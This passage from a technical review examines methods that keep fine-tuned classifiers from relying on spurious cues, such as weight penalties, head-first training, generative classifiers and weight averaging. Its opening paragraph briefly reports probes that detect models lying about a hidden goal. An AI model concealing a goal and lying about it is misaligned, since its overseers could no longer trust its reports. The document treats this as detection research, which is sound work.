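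*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on what it calls the most diverse dataset of falsehoods so far. The probes were highly effective on models that lie about a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. Unlike simple linear probes, they also combine information across layers and text positions, so the variety of the training data may explain only part of the improvement.

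## Trials of regularisation

Fine-tuning on 16 reviews can change all of RoBERTa-large's roughly 350 million weights. Regularisation makes training favour some solutions unless the labels provide enough evidence against them, and for a pretrained model it usually favours solutions close to the original model. If the model already represents tone well, it needs only a small change to sort reviews by tone, which leaves less room for learning directors' names.

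### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues, who found that challenge scores fell as they added labels, tried to prevent this by changing the training loss to

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

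The penalty simplifies elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to keep a network from losing an old skill while it learns a new one. Their method multiplies each weight's squared distance by an estimate of how much the weight matters to the old task. The estimate requires data from the old task, here the pretraining text. Utama and colleagues avoided needing this data by treating every weight as equally important.

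An example with one weight shows what the penalty does. Suppose the pretrained value is 0 and the labelled examples alone would set the weight to 2. Let the ordinary loss be $\frac{c}{2}(\theta-2)^2$, where the curvature $c$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from 2. With equal mixing ($\alpha = 0.5$) and $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is lowest at

$$\theta = \frac{2c}{c+1}.$$

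Strong evidence, with a curvature of 4, moves the weight to 1.6. Weak evidence, with a curvature of 0.25, moves it only to 0.4.

In a logistic regression at the start of training, the curvature for a word's weight is proportional to the share of examples that contain the word. A chance cue such as "screenplay", found in five of 16 reviews, has less than a third of the curvature of a cue found in all 16, so the penalty shrinks its weight more. But every review in the film archive names a director, so the training data can support the names as strongly as tone, and the penalty can't separate a spurious cue that strong from a core feature.

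If tone and name agree in every review, the labels determine only the sum of their two weights. Suppose the loss on the labels is lowest at a sum of 2, with a curvature of 4, and both weights start at 0. With the same penalty as before, both end at 0.89, and the name supplies half the score. If pretraining has set the weight on tone to 1, the weights end at 1.44 and 0.44, and the name supplies about 24%. Ordinary gradient descent from the same start would give 1.5 and 0.5, so nearly all of the improvement comes from pretraining. A penalty 20 times as strong would cut the name's share to 11%, but it would also limit the growth of the weight on tone.

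### The trial with 512 examples per label

Utama and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-large with the fill-in-the-blank prompt, setting $\lambda$ to 5,000. They also tried freezing the first 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers. Freezing a layer amounts to an infinite penalty on its weights, while the remaining layers can change freely.

The table gives median scores over five random samples of 512 examples per label. Each training task's challenge set is in the column to its right. Utama and colleagues label the QQP and PAWS scores as F1 and the others as accuracy.

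| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| First 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| First 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
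| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| New head instead of a prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

The penalty raised all three challenge scores by 5 to 8 points and lowered the in-distribution scores by 0.5 to 1.6. It reversed about two-thirds of the drop that fine-tuning had caused on HANS, but only about a third on PAWS and the Scramble Test, so all three scores stayed below those of the model without labelled examples.

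These gains don't prove that the penalised model makes better use of word order. On HANS, for example, predicting "entailment" less often could also raise the score.

Freezing layers gave mixed results. With 18 frozen layers, the HANS score was slightly higher than with the penalty, but the MNLI score fell by almost 8 points and the Scramble score by almost 5. With six frozen layers, the HANS score got slightly worse. Only the PAWS score improved at every depth. The cue may depend on different layers in different tasks, in which case no single choice of frozen layers would suit all three.

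Utama and colleagues also compared sample sizes on MNLI and HANS. The penalty helped most at around 32 examples per label, and its benefit levelled off with larger samples. The benefit was strongest on the HANS pairs that test the most general form of overlap, where the model had scored highest before fine-tuning.

The peak may partly reflect the training schedule. Utama and colleagues increased $\alpha$ during training, which gradually weakened the penalty relative to the ordinary loss:

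$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01(t-t_0)}},$$

where $t$ is the training step and $t_0$ is 60% of the total number of steps. By the end of a 1,000-step run, the effective penalty $\lambda(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is about 92. After a 100-step run it is still about 3,350. If smaller samples meant shorter runs, they also had a much stronger penalty at the end of training.

This 2021 experiment used a model that is now old, but it directly tested a regulariser against a known cue at few-shot sample sizes. The other designs below have mostly been tested on much larger training sets.

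### Keeping words near their old neighbours

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* examined how fine-tuning changes the vectors of individual words. In pretrained RoBERTa, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" were similar-looking names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". After fine-tuning on SST-2's film reviews, they included words of praise, such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

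The researchers proposed a family of regularisers called NFL, short for "doN't Forget your Language". The first freezes the encoder and trains only a classification head. The second penalises changes in the direction of each word's vector, and the third penalises changes in the weights, as Utama and colleagues did. The fourth, prompt tuning, freezes the original weights and trains 40 extra vectors that steer the model.

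To test them, the researchers sampled 50,000 Amazon reviews and filtered the training reviews so that "book" went with praise and "movie" with criticism. They did the same with 50,000 online comments, linking "people" to toxicity. The table gives accuracy on data with the planted correlation and on texts that contain a planted word but come from data without it.

| Method | Reviews, in-distribution | Reviews, correlation removed | Comments, in-distribution | Comments, correlation removed |
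|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen encoder | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on word vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The weight penalty did far better here than in Utama and colleagues' trial. On reviews, it cut the gap from 42.4 points to 4.0 and lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.4 points. It also beat retraining the head of an ordinarily fine-tuned model on unfiltered reviews, which used extra information and reached 88.9% once the correlation was gone.

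The neighbour explanation is less convincing than the accuracy results. The researchers scored each word by how much the classifier's predictions for the word's 100 nearest neighbours changed during fine-tuning. For "movie", the score was 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.8 with the weight penalty and 2.3 with the word-vector penalty. If distorted neighbours were the main problem, the word-vector penalty should have worked best, but it was 5.6 points less accurate than the weight penalty once the correlation was gone. A frozen encoder can't distort any word vector, yet it still had a 12.2-point gap on reviews, so its head must have learned to use the planted words from undistorted vectors.

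NFL needs no list of suspect words during training, but it relies on the pretrained model being free of the cue. It would therefore preserve an association between a group's name and toxicity that the model had learned from its pretraining text. The researchers did not test NFL with few labels.

### Training the head before the encoder

When fine-tuning starts with a random head, the early errors come mostly from the head, but the updates also change the encoder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) studies LP-FT, which trains the head first, as a remedy.

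A simplified version of their argument uses two measurements of a review. Let $x_1$ be praise in words that appear in the film archive, and $x_2$ praise in words that appear only in the newspaper, so $x_2$ is always 0 in the archive. The correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. The encoder computes $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1, their ideal value. The head multiplies $h$ by a weight $v$.

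Training only the head gives $v = 1$, which is right for both sources. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but it can't change $b_2$ because no training review contains the newspaper's words. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The classifier then scores every archive review correctly but gives the newspaper's praise only 79% of its proper weight. If fine-tuning had started from the trained head, the error would already have been zero and the encoder would not have changed.

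Kumar and colleagues proved a similar result for larger linear networks. Under their conditions, fine-tuning from a random head leaves errors outside the range of the training data at every step, so stopping early doesn't remove them.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts, using training sets of about 20,000 to over a million images. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution. Training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT, which trains the head before fine-tuning the whole network, gave 85.7% and 68.9%. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3% out-of-distribution, compared with 67.1% for the head alone.

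The advantage of a frozen encoder depended on the size of the shift. On a newly collected test set that closely resembled the training data, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training only the head scored 82.7%. LP-FT did best there too, with 93.5%.

The measurements of the encoder support the theory less clearly. On one set of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the vectors of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, which is 89% as far. In the example above, by contrast, the encoder's response to the newspaper's words doesn't change at all. LP-FT moved both kinds of image nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, so it preserved the encoder as intended.

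The theory doesn't require a spurious cue. It concerns features that are absent from the training sample, whereas the directors' names are in every review. LP-FT can be used without knowing what the cue is, but it has no means of removing one. A head trained on the archive can give the names a large weight in the first stage, and the second stage starts from that head.

The benefit may be smaller for few-shot language models that use a fill-in-the-blank prompt, since these have no randomly initialised head. In Utama and colleagues' trial, the model with a new head did worse than the prompted model on all three tasks and all three challenge sets. For image classifiers, Singh and colleagues tested LP-FT with fewer labels, and the results varied between datasets and sample sizes.

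### Large learning rates

A larger learning rate, which makes each training update larger, is almost the opposite of a weight penalty because it lets the model move further. Barsbey and colleagues argue that it can still reduce reliance on a cue by making the counterexamples more influential.

Early in training, a network often relies on the cue. Large updates make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confident in its mistakes. Suppose a batch contains nine reviews where the director's name predicts the right label and one counterexample, and the network favours the label the name predicts by a margin of 2. Each of the nine has a logistic loss of $\ln(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$, while the counterexample has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{2}) \approx 2.13$, about 65% of the batch's total. If the margin doubles to 4, the counterexample accounts for 96%. The next update then mostly corrects that one mistake,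 which weakens the network's reliance on the cue.

In the main experiments, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 to 60,000 images and tested them on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit was the cue and its shape was the core feature. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates they tried.

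| Core feature and cue | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, colour | small fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit shape, colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Object, accompanying digit | small fully connected network | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Object, accompanying digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

The learning rate mattered a great deal for ResNet-18 but little for the small networks. Other settings could have similar effects. In a separate comparison on the coloured digits, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, and the best ordinary weight penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, gave 89.7%. On a dataset that paired two digits, the weight penalty was slightly ahead, at 97.1% against 96.4%. Combining a high learning rate with a weight penalty gave the best result on both datasets.

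Most of these networks started from random weights. The experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning took an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the 162,770 celebrity photographs. The transformer's worst-group accuracy remained poor, ranging from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates, so changing the learning rate helped much less than it had on the coloured digits.

This method doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, but its mechanism works only if the training data contain counterexamples. Among the coloured digits, 2.5% of the images, or about 1,500, were counterexamples. A sample of 16 reviews may contain none, in which case larger steps would have no mistakes to amplify and might only move the model further from its pretrained weights. Barsbey and colleagues did not test the method with few labels.

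### Causal calibration

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, tried to train the head directly to rely on core features. They first fine-tuned BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 features and a penalty on correlations between those features. They then retrained only the head, with two changes to the loss.

One regularisation method is meant to favour features that cause the right answer. For each training example, it deletes one feature at a time and compares the classifier's output before and after. A feature is both necessary and sufficient if the answer is right with it and wrong without it. If the probability of the right label is $p$ with the feature and $q$ without it, the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient is at least $\max(0,\, p - q)$.

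Zhou and Zhu's formula subtracts $1-q$, the probability of a wrong label without the feature, instead of $q$, the probability of the right one. If deleting a feature lowers the probability of the right label from 0.9 to 0.8, the standard bound is 0.1, but their formula gives 0.7. Used as written, it rewards a head that still gives the right answer after losing any one feature. This would spread the head's reliance over many features, which may be useful, but it wouldn't identify the necessary ones.

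Even the standard bound would measure only which features affect the classifier's predictions. If the head relies on Spielberg's name, deleting that feature changes the prediction, so the name looks necessary. Distinguishing the name from tone requires examples in which the two predict different labels.

The other change to the loss gives more weight to the training examples that the first model misclassified, on the assumption that they are likely counterexamples. It therefore needs no labels for the cue. But a few-shot classifier usually fits all of its training examples, which leaves no misclassified ones to reweight.

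The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the full method.

| Dataset and cue | Training examples | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, calibrated | Average, ordinary | Average, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, mentions of identity groups | 269,338 | 57.4% | 70.7% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI, negation words | 206,175 | 67.9% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Yelp reviews, writing style | 1,810 | 85.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
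| Beer reviews, topic of an added comment | 1,235 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Worst-group accuracy improved most on the two large datasets, where average accuracy fell. On the smaller ones, it rose by 3 to 4 points with almost no loss of average accuracy. But even the beer reviews have about 500 examples in the smaller class and 740 in the larger, and roughly a quarter of these examples are counterexamples. Zhou and Zhu did not test the method on smaller samples, which would be much less certain to include enough counterexamples.

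On the Yelp reviews, they also tested the parts of the method separately. The correlation penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%. Adding either the deletion test or the reweighting raised it to 87.0%, and all three together raised it to 88.7%. Replacing their weights with those from an earlier method raised it slightly further, to 89.2%.

These differences are small for results from a single training run. The published percentages are consistent with a worst group of roughly 230 to 240 test reviews, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The evidence is stronger for the whole method than for any one part, because worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets when the whole method was used.

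### Choosing the strength without knowing the cue

A method that can be trained without information about the cue may still need that information for tuning. In Utama and colleagues' trial, the penalty lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 82.7%. Someone who chose $\lambda$ by testing on ordinary MNLI pairs would therefore have used no penalty, even though the penalty helped on HANS.

The NFL researchers compared penalty weights from 1 to 20,000 and chose 15,000. They justified large weights by the considerable gains on data without the planted correlation and the little loss in-distribution. Zhou and Zhu's deletion term also has a strength setting, and for Yelp they used the value with the highest worst-group accuracy. Calculating that accuracy requires cue labels for at least some examples.

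Ordinary validation can also hide the benefit of a good learning rate. If 2.5% of the validation examples are counterexamples, a 25-point improvement on them raises overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. A few-shot user with 16 validation examples couldn't detect so small a change. LP-FT is easier to choose because it also had the highest average in-distribution accuracy in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

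A user without counterexamples could instead fix the strength in advance. Utama and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for three tasks, and the challenge score improved on each. This is some evidence that one setting can transfer between tasks, although all three involved comparing two sentences and had the same kind of cue.

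## Trials of hybrid models

Regularisation changes how a single model learns from its labels. A hybrid model adds a second model or training objective, which might supply information that 16 reviews can't. The added component can be a model of the input, the pretrained model before fine-tuning, or a model built to rely on the cue.

### Classification by Bayes' rule

A generative classifier learns how probable an input is under each label, then works backwards to the label:

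$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

The simplest version for text treats words as independent given the label, so each word contributes separately to the score. In the film archive, Spielberg's name is nine times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, which adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of "positive". Suppose "boring" and "tedious" are each five times as likely in a negative review, so each subtracts $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. A negative review that names Spielberg and contains both words scores about −1.0, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the review contains only one of them, it scores about 0.6 and the classifier wrongly labels it positive.

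If a discriminative classifier can label a review correctly from the director's name, it gets little training signal about what "boring" indicates. A generative classifier also has to predict the word "boring", and the name helps little with that, so learning how the rest of the review depends on the label still lowers its training loss.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak looked for this effect in networks trained to recognise toxic online comments. Comments that fitted the spurious correlation soon stopped contributing to the discriminative network's updates, but in the generative network they contributed about as much as the counterexamples throughout training.

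A classifier that applies Bayes' rule still uses the name in its decision, though. A perfect model of the archive's reviews would give the name the weight justified by its reliability in the archive, which is too much for a newspaper with different reviewers. A generative classifier can be more robust only if the core features provide stronger evidence than the cue and the classifier learns this from its sample.

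### Discriminant analysis with 16 examples

Li and colleagues studied this in a simulation with 1,026 inputs. The core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The cue is $+B$ or $-B$, and its sign matches the label's 90% of the time. The other 1,024 inputs are pure noise.

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The clouds have different centres, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, but share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the inputs vary within a class. Bayes' rule then gives a linear classifier with weights

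$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

When the inputs vary independently within each class, each input's weight is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. With unlimited data and $B = 1$, the core feature gets a weight of $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$. The cue's averages differ by 1.6 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 4.4, or 5% of the core feature's.

In the simulation, discriminant analysis gave the cue almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, and it was about as accurate on counterexamples as on other examples. Logistic regression relied heavily on the cue until it had thousands of examples. The two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

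When Li and colleagues raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, discriminant analysis lost its advantage and did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on counterexamples. The likely reason is that, under the formula, the core feature's ideal weight falls to 5.6 while the cue's stays at 4.4. Even with unlimited data, discriminant analysis would therefore misclassify about 37% of counterexamples. Logistic regression would misclassify about 16%, because it doesn't assume that a cue with only two values follows a bell curve.

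The core feature could realistically be noisy. Tone may be obvious in some reviews and barely detectable in others, while a director's name is equally clear in all of them.

### The missing covariance matrix

Another weakness of the result for 16 examples is that the estimated covariance matrix for the 1,026 inputs has no inverse, because the examples vary in at most 14 directions once the two class averages are subtracted. Li and colleagues give a formula that uses the inverse but don't say what they used in its place, and that choice can determine how much weight the cue gets.

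In a sample without counterexamples, again with $B = 1$ and only the core feature and the cue, the cue doesn't vary within a class. The pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse, ignores directions without variation and so gives the cue a weight of zero. It would discard a perfectly reliable core feature in the same way, so the zero weight isn't evidence of robustness.

Another standard remedy adds a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the core feature gets a weight of $2/0.0325 \approx 62$ and the cue gets $2/0.01 = 200$. The cue now dominates because it seems perfectly consistent. Nearly a fifth of 16-example samples have no counterexample to a cue that holds 90% of the time, so the problem would be common in few-shot tasks.

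Discriminant analysis can also assume that all inputs have the same variance and are uncorrelated. It then assigns each query to the class whose average is nearest in squared distance, so the class-average classifier is a generative classifier too. In the simulated data, its weight on the cue would be 80% of its weight on the core feature, however consistent the core feature is. This fits the *SpurAudio* results, in which class-average heads lost accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Bayes' rule gives little protection without a good estimate of how much each feature varies.

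Li and colleagues also compared discriminant analysis and logistic regression on 32 examples with about 1,024 inputs, varying the strength of the cue and the noise. Discriminant analysis was usually more accurate both in-distribution and under shift when the noise was strong, and logistic regression was more accurate on both when it was weak. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression was often more accurate in-distribution and discriminant analysis more accurate under shift.

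### Generative classifiers on full training sets

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, they added noise to it, had the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model that starts each comment with a marker for its label, then chose the label under which the comment was most probable.

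The table compares these classifiers with ordinary discriminative networks. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy for the birds, hair colour and comments. For the tissue slides they show accuracy at a new hospital, and for the satellite images they show accuracy in the worst region in later years.

| Task | In-distribution, discriminative | In-distribution, generative | Under shift, discriminative | Under shift, generative |
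|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under distribution shift on all five tasks, without anyone having to identify the spurious cue or tune the models on counterexamples. On toxic comments, however, accuracy in the worst group rose by 8 points while average accuracy fell by 11.

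These results all come from full training sets, the smallest of which has 4,795 bird pictures, so they don't show that a generative network would work with 16 examples. Even with 4,795 pictures, the diffusion model eventually overfitted, which lowered its classification accuracy. For the tissue slides, a model 5.5 times as large was less accurate at the new hospital than the smaller one.

The comparison also leaves out most of the benefit of pretraining. Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on both sides from scratch, which partly explains the very low score of 32.2% on birds. Sagawa and colleagues tested a network that started from pretrained weights, and it scored 60.0% on its worst group on the same pictures.

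The diffusion models used a pretrained component to compress each image. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to the training images, worst-group accuracy on birds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The lower figure is still almost twice the discriminative score, but the pretrained component accounts for a large part of the gain on birds, the smallest dataset. On the tissue slides, the simple method worked slightly better than the pretrained component.

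For hair colour, they also tried a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet labels. Pretraining helped but did not significantly close the gap with the generative classifier.

### Adding a model of the text to a discriminative objective

A hybrid model is meant to keep the accuracy of a discriminative classifier while also learning to model the input. Li and colleagues tested this on toxic comments by moving the label marker from the start of each comment to the end, so that the language model learned to predict the words without the label and then the label from the words.

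| Training objective | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the text given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The combined objective made almost no difference. All three versions had the same architecture and number of parameters, so model size can't explain the result.

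In principle, the last two objectives describe the same thing, because

$$\ln p(x) + \ln p(y \mid x) = \ln p(y) + \ln p(x \mid y).$$

A perfect model would give the same classifier whether the label marker came before or after the text. In practice, when the marker comes last, the network predicts the label in a separate final step and can use a cue to do so, even if it has learned a great deal about the text. When the marker comes first, it can influence the prediction of every word.

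For someone choosing a classifier, the table overstates the advantage of the purely generative objective. A different kind of discriminative network, which processes the whole comment in both directions, had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, so the generative model's advantage over it is 8 points rather than 26.

This trial tested one way of mixing the objectives on one full-size dataset. It shows that adding a model of the input to the training loss isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out a hybrid that averages the outputs of separately trained generative and discriminative classifiers.

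### Generative text classifiers on small samples

Other studies have tested generative text classifiers with few labels, but only on data from the same source as the training data. In *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, Ding and Gimpel (2019) trained small recurrent networks from scratch on six datasets. They compared a discriminative network with a plain generative one and with a generative one that has a latent variable, which is a category the model learns without labels. In sports news, for example, the category might separate match reports from transfer news, so the model can represent the two kinds of story differently.

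The table shows accuracy on AG News, which has four topics. The discriminative figures come from the differences that Ding and Gimpel report.

| Labelled examples per class | Discriminative | Generative | Generative with latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.2% | 35.1% | 47.4% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 86.1% |

The latent-variable version consistently did best on small samples. The plain generative classifier needed between 20 and 100 examples per class to overtake the discriminative one here. On DBpedia, which involves sorting encyclopedia entries by type, it was already ahead by about 31 points with five examples per class. On restaurant and business reviews, it was only slightly better than guessing with five or 20 examples per class.

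Ding and Gimpel chose the stopping point and the number of latent categories on development sets, so they used more labels than the table shows. Their networks are also far weaker than current pretrained models, which can often do such tasks without any labels.

In *Generative or Discriminative*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained networks with 1, 6 or 12 layers from scratch on nine datasets, using both the full training sets and samples of 128 to 4,096 examples in total.

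With one layer, all the methods performed close to chance on small samples, and only the discriminative network improved much with more data. With six layers, a diffusion model for text was the best choice for small samples. With 12 layers, the generative networks did better on small samples, but their lead shrank as the samples grew. A generative classifier therefore needs enough capacity to model the text before it has an advantage over a discriminative one.

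They also tested putting the label before or after the text. On small samples, putting it before generally gave better results, and the results varied less between runs. On larger samples, the opposite was true. This fits the toxic-comment experiment, in which the label-last version had higher in-distribution accuracy on a full training set.

Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold under distribution shift. Their tests with damaged text, again on full training sets, show that modelling the whole input doesn't make a classifier robust to every kind of change. The 12-layer generative language model lost a tenth of its best score when about 38% of the words were missing. The discriminative network had the same drop with 51% missing, and the diffusion model with 54%.

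### Averaging with the pretrained model

A zero-shot model such as CLIP has never seen the sample, so it can't have picked up cues from it. WiSE-FT, the method introduced by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, mixes its weights with those of the fine-tuned version:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

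If training changed only a linear head, this is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Suppose a pretrained model gives a negative review of a Spielberg film a score of −3 because of its tone, and a head trained on the archive gives it +2 because of the name. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average is −0.5, so the review is correctly classified as negative. If the tone were fainter and the pretrained model's score were −1, the average would be +0.5 and the review would be misclassified as positive.

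The method works best if each classifier is more confident on the data it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP, where a head trained on all of ImageNet was more confident on ImageNet photographs and the zero-shot version was more confident on shifted data.

When fine-tuning changes the whole network, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless classifier. It works here, probably because one network was fine-tuned from the other and accuracy stays high along the line between their weights. Averaging scores also improved robustness, but it requires running both networks on every input.

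Ordinary fine-tuning on the full ImageNet training set raised a large CLIP model's in-distribution accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%. An equal mixture of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scored 86.8% and 76.9%, better than either model alone on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalising distance from the pretrained weights, the method that helped on HANS and PAWS, but no penalty strength matched the best results of averaging.

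Mixing in a pretrained model can help even when that model does poorly on the task by itself. On animals photographed by camera traps, the zero-shot model scored only 15.5 out of 100 at new locations, but mixing it in raised the fine-tuned model's score from 39.9 to 46.1. The pretrained model's predictions must still carry some useful information. On tissue slides, CLIP did no better than chance, and Singh and colleagues' equal mixture scored far below the fine-tuned network alone.

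### Averaging with few labels

Wortsman and colleagues ran one comparison against a competing method, CoOp, under distribution shift. The comparison used a smaller CLIP model, an equal mixture and 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total.

| Method | ImageNet | Artworks and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labelled images | 68.3% | 77.6% | 48.2% |
| CoOp | 71.7% | 75.3% | 47.9% |
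| WiSE-FT, head only | 73.0% | 77.6% | 49.1% |
| WiSE-FT, whole image encoder | 72.4% | 78.5% | 49.7% |

CoOp gained accuracy on ImageNet but lost some on both shifted datasets. WiSE-FT gained more than CoOp on ImageNet and lost no accuracy under shift, where it gained at most 1.5 points over zero-shot CLIP.

The comparison omits the fine-tuned models before averaging, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from averaging. Fine-tuning may have done little harm for averaging to undo, since in Wang and colleagues' trial, fine-tuning on 16 images per class slightly improved accuracy on artworks.

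Wortsman and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images from 1 to 50 per class on seven datasets. They trained only the head and tested without a distribution shift. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the trained head, and mixtures close to the zero-shot model worked best. With more images, the best mixture moved towards the trained head. The usual recommendation of $\alpha = 0.5$ may therefore give a one-shot head too much influence. Changing $\alpha$ requires no retraining, but choosing a value takes labelled data, ideally from a shifted distribution.

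In 2025, *Beyond Class Tokens* compared another method of this type, Tip-Adapter-F, with CoOp. Tip-Adapter-F adds CLIP's zero-shot scores to scores based on a query's similarity to the labelled images. With 16 images per class, it beat CoOp by 2.6 points on ImageNet and by 1.3 points each on a newly collected test set and on sketches. Better object recognition could explain all of these gains, as it could for the paper's own method.

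*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning still severely reduces accuracy under shift, the problem that averaging addresses. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that tuning CLIP's prompts on a few labelled images lowered its accuracy on a general image collection and on types of aircraft. WiSE-FT is still a standard baseline, for example in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), though the models there were fine-tuned on ImageNet rather than on a few labels.

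Some averages of this kind include no model that is independent of the sample. The MSN encoder can't classify without a trained head, so Singh and colleagues averaged a version with a trained head and a version with further fine-tuning, both of which had learned from the same labelled images. If those images contain an inherited cue, both versions can rely on it, and averaging them won't remove it.

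### Training against a cue-only model

While averaging adds a model that should be free of the cue, a product of experts pairs the main classifier with a model that relies on the cue. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, then rescales the products to add up to one. Training on the result updates only the main classifier, which is then used alone.

With two labels, let $m$ be the main model's log-odds for the correct label and $c$ the cue model's. The loss on one example is

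$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(m+c)}\right),$$

and the size of its gradient with respect to $m$ is one minus the combined probability of the correct label.

When the main model is undecided ($m = 0$), the gradient in ordinary training has size 0.5. If the cue model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.1. On a counterexample, where the cue model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, it grows to 0.9.

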